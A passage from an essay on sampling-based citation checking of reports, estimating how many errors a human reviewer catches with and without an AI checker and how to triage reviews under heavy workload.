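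When a corrected report comes back, the reviewer should draw a new random sample of claims. Someone may have corrected only the claims that failed, as Deloitte did when it replaced the invented book with one real chapter. The old sample would then pass even if the rest of the report hadn't changed.

Under this plan, the reviewer checks the citations of only 240 of the week's 4,000 claims. If 5 per cent of both decisive and other claims are wrong, there are 200 errors, and these checks will catch about 7 of them. The plan protects the decisive claims and identifies the worst reports, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

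An AI checker could help the reviewer catch many more errors. Suppose it finds 60 per cent of the 200 errors, the same share as the checker in *To Err Is Human*, and half of its flags are false alarms. It would flag 240 claims, and checking them would take all 20 hours set aside for citation checks. If the reviewer again recognised 60 per cent of the real errors among them, they would catch 72 instead of 7. In practice, they would have to divide the time between flagged claims and decisive ones. They should also draw the random claims from those the checker didn't flag. About 2 per cent of these would still be wrong, and the errors might be easier to miss because they would be rarer.

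If 40 reports arrive the next week, the reviewer could spend an hour on each, but would probably approve more of them without a proper look, as the software reviewers did. It would be safer to review the 20 that matter most and mark the others as unreviewed. He and colleagues similarly advise software companies to decide beforehand which changes can go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer check.
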